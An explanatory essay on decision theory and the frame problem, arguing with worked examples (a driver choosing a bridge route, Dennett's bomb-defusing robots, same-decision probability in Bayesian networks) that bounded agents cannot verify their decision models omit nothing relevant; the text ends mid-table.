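# Why bounded agents cannot verify that a decision model includes all relevant knowledge, and what idealised decision theories assume instead

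## What is a decision model, and how can it leave out something that matters?

A decision model is a simplified description of a choice. It lists the acts open to an agent, the states of the world that the agent cannot control, and the outcome of each act in each state. Each state has a probability, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is. The agent can use these to work out which act does best on average. Decision theory is the study of such calculations and the rules behind them. People use it to make decisions, to judge afterwards whether a decision was rational, and to explain or predict what others do. It has applications in economics, law, political science and philosophy.

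Every decision model leaves things out. Usually this does no harm, since most facts have no bearing on the choice. But some missing fact, or combination of missing facts, might reverse the result, and an agent with limited time and memory cannot check every possibility. So the agent assumes that adding whatever is missing would not change the choice, though in general it cannot verify this. Some theorists describe ideal agents who do not need the assumption, while others ask when a limited agent may rely on it anyway.

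### Acts, states, outcomes and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the parts of a decision model with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The acts are taking it and leaving it at home. The states are rain and no rain, and states must be defined so that exactly one of them is true. The outcomes are the things the walker cares about for their own sake: being dry but encumbered, being wet, or being dry with free hands. Probabilities usually represent the agent's degrees of belief, and utilities represent the agent's preferences, which need not be selfish.

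The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, with each weighted by the probability of the state that would bring it. For an act $A_i$, states $S_1$ to $S_m$ and outcomes $O_{ij}$, Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, writes it as

$$EU(A_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p(S_j)\,u(O_{ij}).$$

Thoma's own example is a person wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. Suppose the chance that the boat is seaworthy is one half. Life on a sound boat has utility 200, life on a leaky one 20, and staying at home 100 either way. The boat then has expected utility 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against 100 for home. Expected utility theory tells the agent to choose an act with the highest total, and that act is the verdict of the model. Here the verdict is the boat. (The formula assumes that the act does not alter the probabilities of the states. Where it does, as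 when insurance makes people careless, rival versions of the theory define expected utility differently, but none of the examples below turns on that dispute.)

A model can have the right acts, the right states and the right ranking of outcomes and still give the wrong verdict if it misstates how much worse one outcome is than another. In the umbrella case, suppose the chance of rain is 0.6 and the utilities are 5 for dry and encumbered, 0 for wet and 10 for dry and free. Taking the umbrella then has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes and the chance of rain are unchanged, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

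### Bounded agents and idealised ones

Thoma calls the two-column boat matrix hopelessly underspecified. The would-be sailor also cares about having enough money for the year, and the exact amount matters, so a proper matrix would need many more columns. No real person could fill them all in, but the agents of classical theory could. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, describes these agents as "unbounded": their attitudes are consistent, they accept every logical consequence of what they believe, and they have a definite opinion on every relevant prospect. An idealised decision theory is a theory of rational choice for such agents, who have no limits on memory or reasoning. A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for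 his proposal to rebuild the theory of choice around bounded agents.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites George Miller's 1956 estimate that human short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work that puts the number closer to four. Thoma's sailor starts with four open questions, about as many as the lower estimate allows: whether there will be a living to make, whether the boat is sound, whether friends will be missed, and how hard the next winter at home will be. Pen and paper help, but only with what the sailor thinks to write down.

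None of this refutes expected utility theory as a standard. Thoma distinguishes using the theory to guide deliberation from using it to judge whether a finished choice was rational, and notes that a theory could work well for the second purpose but badly for the first. For example, an agent who is poor at estimating expected utilities might do better with a rule of thumb. The difference between the two uses is easiest to see in a case small enough to calculate completely.

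### A driver, a bridge and a marathon

A driver has to deliver medicine and can go by the bridge or by the road. The bridge route is worth 100 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed. The road is worth 50 whatever happens. The bridge closes only if a marathon takes place today and its route crosses the bridge. The driver gives the marathon a probability of 0.25 and the crossing a probability of 0.4, and takes the two to be independent, meaning that learning one would not alter the probability of the other. Their probabilities therefore multiply:

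| | Route crosses the bridge (0.4) | Route avoids the bridge (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| **Marathon today (0.25)** | closed: 0.10 | open: 0.15 |
| **No marathon today (0.75)** | open: 0.30 | open: 0.45 |

The bridge is closed only in the top left cell, so it is open with probability 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.9. Taking the bridge has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 = 90, well above the road's 50, so the driver sets off for the bridge.

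In fact the driver read last week that the marathon is today, and also read that its route crosses the bridge. Neither fact comes to mind at the moment of choice. Had the driver recalled one or both, the figures would have been these:

| What the driver recalls | Probability that the bridge is open | Bridge | Road | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.9 | 90 | 50 | bridge |
| Only the marathon | 0.6 | 60 | 50 | bridge |
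| Only the route | 0.75 | 75 | 50 | bridge |
| Both facts | 0 | 0 | 50 | road |

If the driver recalls only the marathon, the bridge is closed exactly when the route crosses it, which has probability 0.4. If the driver recalls only the route, the bridge is closed exactly when there is a marathon, which has probability 0.25. If the driver recalls both, the closure is certain and the road is the better choice.

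### Changing a probability and changing the verdict

A fact is evidentially relevant to a model if it can change a probability in it. Both of the driver's facts are evidentially relevant, since the marathon by itself lowers the value of the bridge by 30 points and the route by itself lowers it by 15. A fact is decision-relevant if it can change the verdict. This is a stricter condition for facts that work through the probabilities. In the example, the bridge remains the better choice as long as its chance of being open is above one half, so a fact can lower that chance considerably without changing the choice. Adding either fact alone to the original model leaves the choice unchanged, but adding both changes it, so only the pair is decision-relevant.

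A fact is therefore relevant to a decision only relative to what the model already contains. Remembering the route changes the driver's choice only if the driver has also remembered the marathon. A conscientious driver who considered each forgotten fact separately, and set it aside if it would not change the plan, would set both aside and drive to a closed bridge.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two notions. *Decision Problems*, the opening chapter of Bradley's finished book, counts a feature as relevant if the choice of action is sensitive to the probability or utility one might reasonably give it. Whether to take an umbrella, for example, depends on the chance of rain but not on the chance of a dust storm on Mars. This is decision relevance, but the chapter then ranks features by how sensitive the expected values are to them, which is a different measure. By that ranking,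 the marathon matters twice as much as the route, though neither changes the choice without the other.

A fact can also change which act is best without changing any probability. If the driver learned that the delivery could wait, so that going by road was worth 95 instead of 50, the road would be the better choice by 95 to 90, even though the bridge was as likely to be open as before. Learning of a ferry worth 95 would add a new act that also beat the 90. *Decision Problems* gives a more realistic example from health insurance. A buyer may compare policies by the income each would leave in sickness and in health, but value the same income differently when ill, perhaps because a sick person has to pay for help that a healthy one does without. The buyer could have every probability right and still overlook this connection between health and the value of money.

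### Forgotten, unobserved and unimagined

The driver's model left out something the driver knew. People do this all the time. The chapter *Bounded Rationality*, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives everyday examples: a shopper forgets the soap, and a walker takes the highway because the nicer way through the park does not come to mind. Its author cannot remember last Monday's dinner, whereas an ideal agent of the standard model would know every dinner of a lifetime. Concentrating harder does not reliably help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which Macrae and MacLeod (1999) gave people twenty "facts" about a fictional island and had half of them practise ten. Those who practised remembered these ten better, but they remembered the other ten worse than people who had not practised at all. If this carries over to deliberation, rehearsing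 the considerations already in a model may make the missing ones harder to remember.

Now suppose the driver had never read about the race but could have telephoned the organisers. The arithmetic in the tables is the same, with "learns" in place of "recalls". Perfect memory would have prevented the original mistake, because the driver had already learned everything needed to choose the road. It would not help a driver who has never read about the race and has not yet called, and neither would faultless logic. Given what this driver knows, 0.9 is the right probability and the bridge is the right choice, even though the bridge is closed. To repair the omission, this driver has to seek new information, which takes time and perhaps money, while the forgetful driver needs only a reminder.

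In both versions, the driver's model includes the marathon, with a probability of 0.25. A driver from a town where nobody has ever closed a street for a race might have no row for it, and would put the bridge at 100. Having no conception of a possibility is called unawareness, and it is different from thinking the possibility unlikely. The model gives an unlikely possibility a small probability, which evidence can raise, but it has no probability for one the agent has never conceived and no sign that anything is missing. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* cites the early industrialists, who could not have allowed for a global greenhouse effect because it was well beyond the science of their day.

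These omissions are not sharply distinct. Steele and Stefánsson use "limited awareness" for any possibility that an agent could not factor into the decision at the time without further evidence or reflection, so their term covers absent-mindedness as well as missing concepts. Their main example falls between the two. A conservationist must choose between releasing a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and continuing to uproot the plants by hand. Her model has one state in which the moth eats the pear and one in which it does not. It leaves out the state in which the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself, as well as acts such as a targeted chemical treatment. She presumably has the concepts of a moth, a native plant and a pest, but has not put them together.

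### The sufficiency assumption

An agent who acts on a model's verdict assumes that nothing left out of the model would change that verdict. This is the sufficiency assumption. It covers combinations of facts as well as single facts, so it fails for the driver's model even though no forgotten fact would change the verdict on its own. It also covers missing acts, states and utilities.

The assumption concerns the model's verdict, so a model can satisfy it and still describe the world very poorly. Steele and Stefánsson mention Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people thought importing coal was a viable alternative. Those who chose hydropower knew nothing about what burning coal would do to the climate, so they lacked one of the best reasons for their choice, but the choice was arguably still right. A more complete model can also give the wrong verdict. A driver who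 remembers the marathon has a fuller and more accurate model than one who remembers nothing, but reaches the same wrong verdict.

Demanding a full description from the start does not settle what is relevant. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the source of the modern decision matrix, defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Even this very demanding definition covers only the relevant aspects, so someone must know which aspects are relevant in order to apply it.

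The philosopher James Joyce sets a condition similar to the sufficiency assumption. As Thoma reports it, Joyce (1999) holds that an agent is rational in using a simplified model to the extent that she is justified in believing that the full model would give the same solution. This compares the simplified model only with the full one, not with the models in between. Suppose that the organisers cancelled the marathon this morning and the driver has not heard. The forgetful driver's verdict, the bridge, now agrees with the verdict on all the facts. Yet recalling only the two facts from last week would send the driver to the road. The sufficiency assumption, read strictly, also rules out such reversals along the way. They matter to anyone who checks a model piece by piece, because a partial check can turn a right verdict into a wrong one.

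Thoma questions whether agents need even Joyce's condition. Deliberation takes time and effort, so an agent might sensibly act on a simple model while fairly sure that the full one would favour something else, provided the simple model's choice is nearly as good. If the bridge were really worth 49 and the road 50, spending an hour to discover this would waste the hour. That seems right, but the agent must still assume that nothing left out would make the chosen act much worse than the best one. The driver with the medicine is wrong about that too, because the chosen act is 50 points worse.

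*A theory of requisite decision models* (1984) defines a requisite model as one whose form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem. A decision analyst and client keep revising the model as long as its results leave them uneasy. They vary the inputs to see how the answer changes, and stop when no new intuitions arise. This is sensible advice, and it might have helped the driver. Anyone who noticed that the recommendation changes once the bridge is more likely closed than open might go on to ask what could close a bridge, and so remember the race. But the stopping point depends on what occurs to the people involved, and a driver in a hurry who sees the bridge ahead by 90 to 50 has little reason to feel uneasy.

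## Why can almost any item of knowledge turn out to matter?

The driver with the medicine could miss something relevant by searching memory by subject. A search limited to traffic, weather and roadworks could leave out the marathon that closed the bridge, because a marathon is sport. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that this kind of shortcut is not guaranteed to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* reports his view that anything could be relevant and nobody can set limits in advance.

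### Fodor's two claims about belief

Fodor called the fixation of belief, the process by which a person comes to accept or reject something, isotropic, meaning that any belief may bear on any other, given suitable further beliefs. For example, a colleague's new running shoes are evidence that the bridge may close if the driver believes that this colleague buys shoes only just before a race and that every race in town crosses the river. If the driver lacks either belief, the shoes are no longer evidence about the bridge. Because a fact's relevance depends on other beliefs in this way, the driver could not sort facts into relevant and irrelevant once and for all.

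Fodor also called belief fixation Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. He meant that the support for a belief depends on the whole body of belief, as well as on the evidence that bears on it directly. Suppose a passer-by tells the driver that the bridge fell into the river overnight. Whether to believe this depends on how much else would have to be false. The morning news did not mention a collapse, and buses marked for the far bank are still going past. The driver cannot work out how much else would have to be false by examining only the passer-by's statement, or any other single belief.

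Both claims rest on an analogy with science. Fodor thought that botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if anyone could find the connection, and that ordinary thinking is similar. The analogy is open to doubt, since scientists can spend decades looking for such a connection and the driver has a minute. It may describe good reasons for changing one's mind better than it describes how people think. But good reasons are what matter for the sufficiency assumption. If a fact about running shoes would be a good reason to take the road, a driver who has not thought about shoes has not verified the model.

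### Two cars

Two unrelated facts can become relevant to each other once a third is known. Kwisthout (2022), in *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, retells an example from the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz. The colour of a friend's car is normally irrelevant to the colour of a neighbour's car, but the two colours become relevant to each other when the friend mentions that she almost mistook the neighbour's car for her own.

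Suppose that each car is independently equally likely to be red or blue, and that the friend could confuse them only if they were the same colour. Before she tells her story, learning that the neighbour's car is red leaves the chance that hers is red at one half. Afterwards, the same discovery makes it certain that hers is red. Yet the story alone doesn't change either car's chance of being red. Pearl and Paz (1986) put the general question in the subtitle of *Graphoids*: "When would x tell you more about y if you already know z?" Someone could be right to dismiss the neighbour's car as irrelevant before hearing the story and wrong to do so afterwards, without having learned anything new about the neighbour.

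Kwisthout thinks that dependence of this kind is too loose a test of relevance. His own test is closer to decision relevance: an unobserved variable is irrelevant if the most probable explanation of the evidence would be the same whatever value the variable turned out to have. (This is the "MAP-independence" of his title.)

By this stricter test, even learning that everything is normal can matter. In one of his examples, a system has no fault with probability 0.6. A conclusion has probability 0.6 if there is no fault and 0.3 if there is one, so its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, slightly less than that of its opposite. Learning that there is no fault raises this to 0.6 and makes the conclusion more probable than its opposite, which an agent who looked only for signs of trouble would miss.

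### The frame problem in logic

Researchers in artificial intelligence met a related difficulty when they tried to write down what a machine needs to know to act. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969 and called it the frame problem. In its original form, it is the logical problem of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the frame problem with two rules: after someone paints an object, it has the new colour, and after someone moves an object, it has the new position. If someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden, it should follow that the object is blue and in the garden. But the rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

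One can add the missing rules, known as frame axioms, which state, for example, that moving an object does not change its colour and painting it does not change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a description with *M* actions and *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* such rules. With 100 actions and 200 properties, that is close to 20,000 rules.

The researchers instead wanted one general rule, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Nobody can list all the rule's exceptions, such as moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes its colour. Logicians have since developed systems that allow a reasoner to withdraw conclusions, and the encyclopedia's entry describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

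### The frame problem as a problem about knowledge

In the logical version of the frame problem, the programmer already knows that moving an object does not change its colour and wants a short way to write this down. Philosophers later used the same name for the wider, epistemological problem of how an agent could know which facts matter.

A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea must update its record of where the cup is, but it need not update the room temperature or the position of the teapot. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot must also update the spoon's position. Many programs follow what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating only the parts of the record that the action was meant to change. This is quick, but it misses the spoon. Checking the whole record would find the spoon, but a robot that knew as much as a person would have an enormous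 record to check after every movement.

Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant does not help, because relevance depends on the task. When the robot moves the cup to make tea, the relevant effect is that it can now fill the cup, but when it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant effect is the bare patch of shelf where the cup stood. A programmer could try to specify which facts are relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw a regress here, because to recognise a context the robot must pick out its relevant features, which it can do only within some broader context.

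### Dennett's three robots

The best-known illustration is a story about three robots in Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels*. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the key and sees that the battery is on a wagon, so it pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but does not work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. It is in much the same position as the driver who had read about both the marathon and its route.

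The designers conclude that a robot should deduce the side effects of its plans as well as the intended effects. Their next model, R1D1, comes up with the same plan and deduces that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is still proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon.

So the designers teach the third robot, R2D1, to identify irrelevant implications and ignore them. R2D1 sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, adding each irrelevant one it finds to a list of things to ignore. It is still doing this when the bomb goes off again.

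R2D1 fails even if it labels every implication correctly as relevant or irrelevant. Before it can put an implication on the list of those to ignore, it has to derive it and judge its relevance, so it does all of R1D1's work and more. Suppose the plan has 100,000 implications, R2D1 processes ten a second, and the bomb goes off after five minutes. R2D1 gets through 3,000 implications in that time. If it takes them in arbitrary order, it has a 3 per cent chance of reaching the one about the bomb before the explosion. Doubling its speed raises the chance to 6 per cent.

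A robot that acts in time must therefore leave most implications alone without first examining them. But then it has not established that they are irrelevant. It can check an implication, which takes time, or skip it, which takes a risk, and with enough implications it has to skip nearly all. (If facts can matter in combination, as the driver's did, there are far more things to check than there are facts.)

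Dennett thinks people face this problem as well as robots. His example is making a midnight snack from leftover turkey, bread and beer. The plan is simple, but it relies on a lot of knowledge that nobody would think to mention, such as that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle. He would also have acted differently if he had learned that the turkey was poisoned or the plate was dirty. Somehow all this knowledge can influence what he does, though he consciously considers almost none of it.

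### The rowing boat

The bomb on the wagon made the plan fail through a side effect, but a plan can also fail because something it needs is missing. McCarthy called this the qualification problem and illustrated it with crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. We can keep adding conditions until the rule for using a boat is almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of another.

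The frame problem and the qualification problem are separable. *Reasoning about Action* (2011), for example, first treats the frame problem in a setting without qualifications and then allows them. In a decision model, the qualification problem affects the entries that look safest. The driver wrote that the bridge route is worth 100 if the bridge is open, which presupposes that the van has fuel and sound tyres, that the road on the far side is passable, and that the medicine is in the van.

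The driver does not have to list all of these, because a single allowance for "something else goes wrong" can cover them. If that has a 2 per cent chance and makes the trip worthless, taking the bridge is worth 0.98 × 90 = 88.2, still well ahead of the road. But the allowance is only reasonable if the driver knows nothing that makes one of the failures likely. For a driver who left the tank nearly empty last night and has forgotten it, 2 per cent is too low.

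### Possible relevance and actual relevance

These arguments leave open the possibility that only a handful of facts matter to any one decision, even if each fact could matter in some situation. Kwisthout, citing Druzdzel and Suermondt (1994), reports that few unobserved variables typically affect a conclusion, though interactions between variables make the relevant ones harder to find. This is some evidence that most things can safely go unexamined, but it comes from models whose variables somebody had already thought worth including.

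It is also unclear what "most things" would mean outside such a model. Fodor made this point by defining a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching the refrigerator off therefore changes a fact about every particle in the universe. No choice depends on whether particles are fridgeons, but the example shows why we cannot establish that a model is adequate by counting how few facts it leaves out. The count depends on which descriptions we allow.

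Knowing that few lottery tickets win does not identify the winner. Similarly, knowing that few items of knowledge matter to a decision does little to help an agent verify its model, because the agent still doesn't know which items they are. The driver could be sure, and right, that almost everything in memory is irrelevant to the bridge, and still drive to a closed bridge because the model left out two relevant facts.

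The arguments also do not show that an agent must go through every fact to find the relevant ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a search engine, which can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" without reading billions of pages, because an index already exists. But the same entry notes that an index helps only once someone knows what to look up, and the puzzle was how anyone knows that. Looking up "bridge" in an index would lead the driver to the article about the race route but not to the colleague's shoes.

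Fodor drew the stronger conclusion that familiar kinds of computation cannot account for this part of thinking. White (2008), in *Causality, Modality, and Explanation*, disputes that inference. He grants that Fodor's criticism probably applies to the mainstream logical treatment of the frame problem, but argues that it does not apply to an alternative by McCain and Turner, because Fodor relies on assumptions about logical form that not every such theory shares. So there may be no general barrier to a machine that reasons sensibly about relevance, but this does not imply that a machine could show it had missed nothing.

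### How people manage

People usually make midnight snacks without trouble. One common explanation is that they use heuristics, rules of thumb that are quick and often right. The philosopher Richard Samuels argues that a process can have access to everything a person knows and still be fast if it uses only a small part of that knowledge each time. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson hold that people attend to whatever is likely to have the largest effect on their beliefs for the least mental effort.

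Fodor replied that such rules limit how much a person considers without explaining why the person tends to consider the right things. He also worried about a regress, since a person would need a further rule to decide which rule to use. The regress is avoidable because a cue can trigger a habit without any decision. A driver who sees brake lights, for example, brakes without choosing among rules. But the first objection stands, because a rule that considered ten facts at random would be just as quick and nearly useless.

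Organised memory is part of the missing explanation. Kwisthout reports Pearl's suggestion that people store knowledge so that what is relevant in a given context is easy to retrieve. Dennett likewise thinks that nobody could store everything they know as one long list of sentences, and notes that even an encyclopedia saves space through its organisation. If things that mattered together in the past come to mind together, people will do well in familiar situations without any search, but badly in some unfamiliar ones. A driver who was once delayed an hour by a marathon will probably think of marathons when next approaching a bridge, whereas someone who has only read about them as a sport may not.

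Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, objects that both sides assume thinking is a kind of computation, so that the task is to find a program that represents which facts are relevant. She argues that computation depends only on the form of symbols, while people respond to what things mean, and meaning involves relations to the world outside the head.

Miracchi's example is the rule that people should bring a gift when a colleague invites them to dinner. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The same words might not be an invitation if the colleague is also a friend who wants advice on how to invite somebody else. A guest may also arrive with a bottle that is not a gift. Miracchi doubts that any formal rule from inputs to outputs could match this social rule. She would rather ask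 how computation, a body and an environment can together produce an agent that is sensitive to meaning, and she is optimistic that someone will build such an agent.

Part of her case is that artificial systems are brittle outside narrow settings. This was easier to defend in 2020 than it is now, because language models can handle many ways of wording an invitation. Her argument about meaning does not depend on that evidence. But even if the argument is correct, it is about how people succeed and gives them no way to check that they have. The driver, for example, understood what a marathon is, but that understanding did not provide such a check.

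### A test with language models

Oka (2025) tested language models on a version of the frame problem in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*. The prompt gives the model the role of a city guide and lists ten facts, including an old café, a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, train delays and mimosa in bloom. A user wants to go to the library, and the model must decide which facts affect the route and suggest one. It must then revise the route because the path by the café is closed and the user also wants to take a train to a museum.

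Oka tested thirteen language models or variants, five times each. GPT-4o, which was also one of the models tested, scored the answers out of 60 on criteria such as the selection of relevant information and adaptability. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The best of the small open models averaged 28.0, and the worst scored zero every time. Even GPT-4o was inconsistent in how it treated one item, some flashing windows in a distant building.

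The scores are weak evidence, as Oka partly acknowledges. No human checked them, five trials are few, and the only judge was one of the models being tested. The prompt also has no map, so no route can be shown to be correct, and the judge could only assess whether an answer sounded reasonable.

A good answer shows that a model can sort ordinary facts sensibly when given a short list of them, which R2D1 never got far enough to do. But the hard part for all three robots and the driver was making the list. Here Oka had already made it, and its ten facts don't include whether the library is open today.

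## How much work would a complete check take?

A decision model may leave out things the agent already knows, as the forgetful driver's did, or things the agent could still find out. To check for omitted knowledge, the agent would compare the model's recommendation with the one it would reach using everything it knows. To check for unobserved facts, it would ask whether any possible values of those facts would reverse the recommendation.

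### Checking stored knowledge

Suppose an agent knows a thousand facts and bases a decision on ten of them. To check whether the other 990 would change the decision, it can decide again using all thousand and compare the results. But it has then done the full calculation that selecting ten facts was meant to avoid, and it might as well act on that result.

The agent can avoid the full calculation if it knows a limit on how far the other 990 facts could shift the comparison. If the chosen act leads by 40 points and the limit is 30, the agent can stop. Adding up the facts' separate effects does not provide such a limit, because facts interact. The driver's two facts lowered the value of the bridge by 30 and 15 points separately, but by 90 together.

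An agent could also do the work in advance and store the right verdict for every combination of facts that might come to mind. Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, so 30 facts need a table with more than a billion rows. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a similar table, which lists a reply for every possible conversation up to a fixed length. That table would be finite but much too large to fit inside the observable universe.

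Philosophers have often ignored how much work this kind of checking takes. Cherniak (1983) calls the idealisation of an agent's memory virtually universal in philosophy, and gives Quine's model of belief as an example.

### Checking 140 beliefs for consistency

Even the simpler task of checking whether all of an agent's stored knowledge could be true together can take an enormous amount of work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cherniak argued in 1986 that an agent with only 140 logically independent beliefs would have about 1.4 tredecillion items to check (a 43-digit number), which would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years.

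The encyclopedia describes these items as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 pairs. The larger number, 2<sup>140</sup> or about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup>, is the number of ways to assign "true" or "false" to 140 statements. Checking every pair would be quick, but it would miss some contradictions. For example, someone might believe that Ann or Bob has the keys, that Ann does not have them, and that Bob does not have them. These three beliefs cannot all be true, even though any two of them can.

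A faster computer would hardly help. The machine would already have to check about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> combinations a second to finish in 20 billion years, and doubling its speed would let it handle only one more belief in the same time.

Going through every combination is a crude method, however, so the size of the number does not show that every set of 140 beliefs is hard to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out that the same problem arises when people check whether the requirements for a conference schedule are consistent, and people still manage to schedule conferences. Showing that beliefs are consistent also does not show that a model includes all the relevant ones. The driver's beliefs about the marathon and the bridge were consistent, but the model left out both, and both were relevant.

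### Same-decision probability

The same-decision probability is the probability that an agent's decision would stay the same if the agent learned facts it has not observed. Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi introduced this measure in 2010. *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) develops it as a way to decide when to stop gathering information.

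The measure applies to a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly. Each variable also has a table of probabilities. In the basic case, the agent acts when the probability of some hypothesis *d* is at least a threshold *T*. Let **e** be the evidence so far, **H** the unobserved variables, and **h** one combination of values for them. The same-decision probability is then

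$$SDP(d,\mathbf{H},\mathbf{e},T)=\sum_{\mathbf{h}}\,[\Pr(d\mid \mathbf{e},\mathbf{h})\ge T]\;\Pr(\mathbf{h}\mid \mathbf{e}).$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the probabilities of the combinations that would leave the decision unchanged. For the driver who could telephone the race organisers, only the combination of a marathon and a route across the bridge would reverse the choice. That combination has probability 0.1, so the same-decision probability is 0.9.

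Chen and colleagues illustrate the formula with two sensors that both read positive. Together the readings give a hypothesis a probability of 0.88, above the threshold of 0.6. But the agent does not know whether each sensor is accurate, stuck on positive, or inverted (showing the opposite of the true value). The table gives the probability of the hypothesis in each case, with the probability of the case itself in brackets.

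| | Second sensor accurate | Second sensor stuck | Second sensor inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First sensor accurate** | 0.90 (0.781) | 0.90 (0.096) | 0.90 (0.001) |
| **First sensor stuck** | 0.82 (0.096) | 0.50 (0.021) | 0.18 (0.001) |
| **First sensor inverted** | 0.10 (0.001) | 0.10 (0.001) | 0.10 (0.0001) |

The probability of the hypothesis stays above 0.6 in four of the nine cases (the whole top row and the first cell of the middle row). Before rounding, the probabilities of these four cases add up to 0.975, so there is a 97.5 per cent chance that learning the state of both sensors would not change the decision.

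Most of the remaining 2.5 per cent comes from the case in which both sensors are stuck. The probability of the hypothesis would be 0.76 if the agent learned only that the first sensor was stuck, and 0.82 if it learned only that the second was. It would make the same decision in either case. Learning that both were stuck would reduce the probability to 0.5 and reverse the decision, much as the driver's two facts did.

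### Passing the threshold is not enough

Many systems stop collecting evidence as soon as a probability passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues use an intruder-detection network to show what this can miss. Its four sensors are right 55, 55, 60 and 65 per cent of the time, whether or not there is an intruder. The probability of an intruder starts at 0.5, and the system raises the alarm if that probability passes 0.55.

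If the first and second sensors read positive, the probability of an intrusion is 0.60, so the system raises the alarm. The same-decision probability is only 52.97 per cent, which is the chance that the fourth sensor reads positive. A negative reading from that sensor would take the probability of an intrusion below the threshold whatever the third sensor showed.

Suppose instead that the third and fourth sensors read positive. The probability of an intrusion is 0.74, and the same-decision probability is 100 per cent, because even if both weaker sensors read negative, the probability of an intrusion would fall only to 0.65. A rule based only on the threshold would treat the two alarms alike, although further readings would cancel the first nearly half the time and could never cancel the second.

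Whether further readings could change a decision depends on how informative the sensors are, as well as on how far the probability is above the threshold. Chen and colleagues show this by changing the sensors' reliability. With a threshold of 0.5, a probability of 0.775 has a same-decision probability of 0.781, while a probability of 0.599 has one of 1.0. Negative readings from both remaining sensors would lower the first probability to 0.496 but the second only to 0.509, because the sensors in the second case are weaker.

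The result can also depend heavily on the threshold. In the first intrusion case, a positive third sensor and a negative fourth would put the probability at 0.547. Lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.54 would therefore raise the same-decision probability from 53 to 76 per cent. *Same-Decision Probability* (Renooij, 2018) works out properties of the measure that let an analyst study this sensitivity.

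A high same-decision probability also does not measure how much is at stake if the decision does change. Chen and colleagues describe a firm that can invest $5 million in a startup or leave the money in the bank and earn $500,000. On present information, the bank is better. The firm could first investigate the founders' idea and the competition. The findings have a 40 per cent chance of favouring investment in one scenario and a 1 per cent chance in another, so the same-decision probabilities are 60 and 99 per cent.

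Yet investigating would raise the firm's expected profit to $1.18 million in both scenarios. In the second, the firm would rarely decide to invest after investigating, but when it did, the investment would have an expected profit of $68.5 million. Chen and colleagues suggest that a cautious firm might not bother to investigate in the second scenario. They acknowledge that this assumes an attitude to risk that the utilities don't include. If the utilities already included it, a 99 per cent chance of making the same decision would be no reason to ignore the other 1 per cent.

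### Checking facts singly and together

The sufficiency assumption requires a same-decision probability of 1, so a probability of 0.975 does not satisfy it. Kwisthout's proposed test of relevance, MAP-independence, is almost the same condition when it covers a whole set of unobserved variables. (MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori" and refers to the most probable explanation.) He notes that a choice between two options with a threshold of one half is MAP-independent of those variables exactly when the same-decision probability is 1.

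He distinguishes a weak version, which considers each variable separately, from a strong version, which considers every combination of their values. An example with two unobserved variables, B and E, shows the difference. B is true with probability 0.6 and E with probability 0.4. If both are true, a conclusion has probability 0.6. If E is true and B is false, it has probability 0.2. If E is false, it has probability 0.3 whether or not B is true.

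| What the agent learns | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.356 |
| B is true | 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42 |
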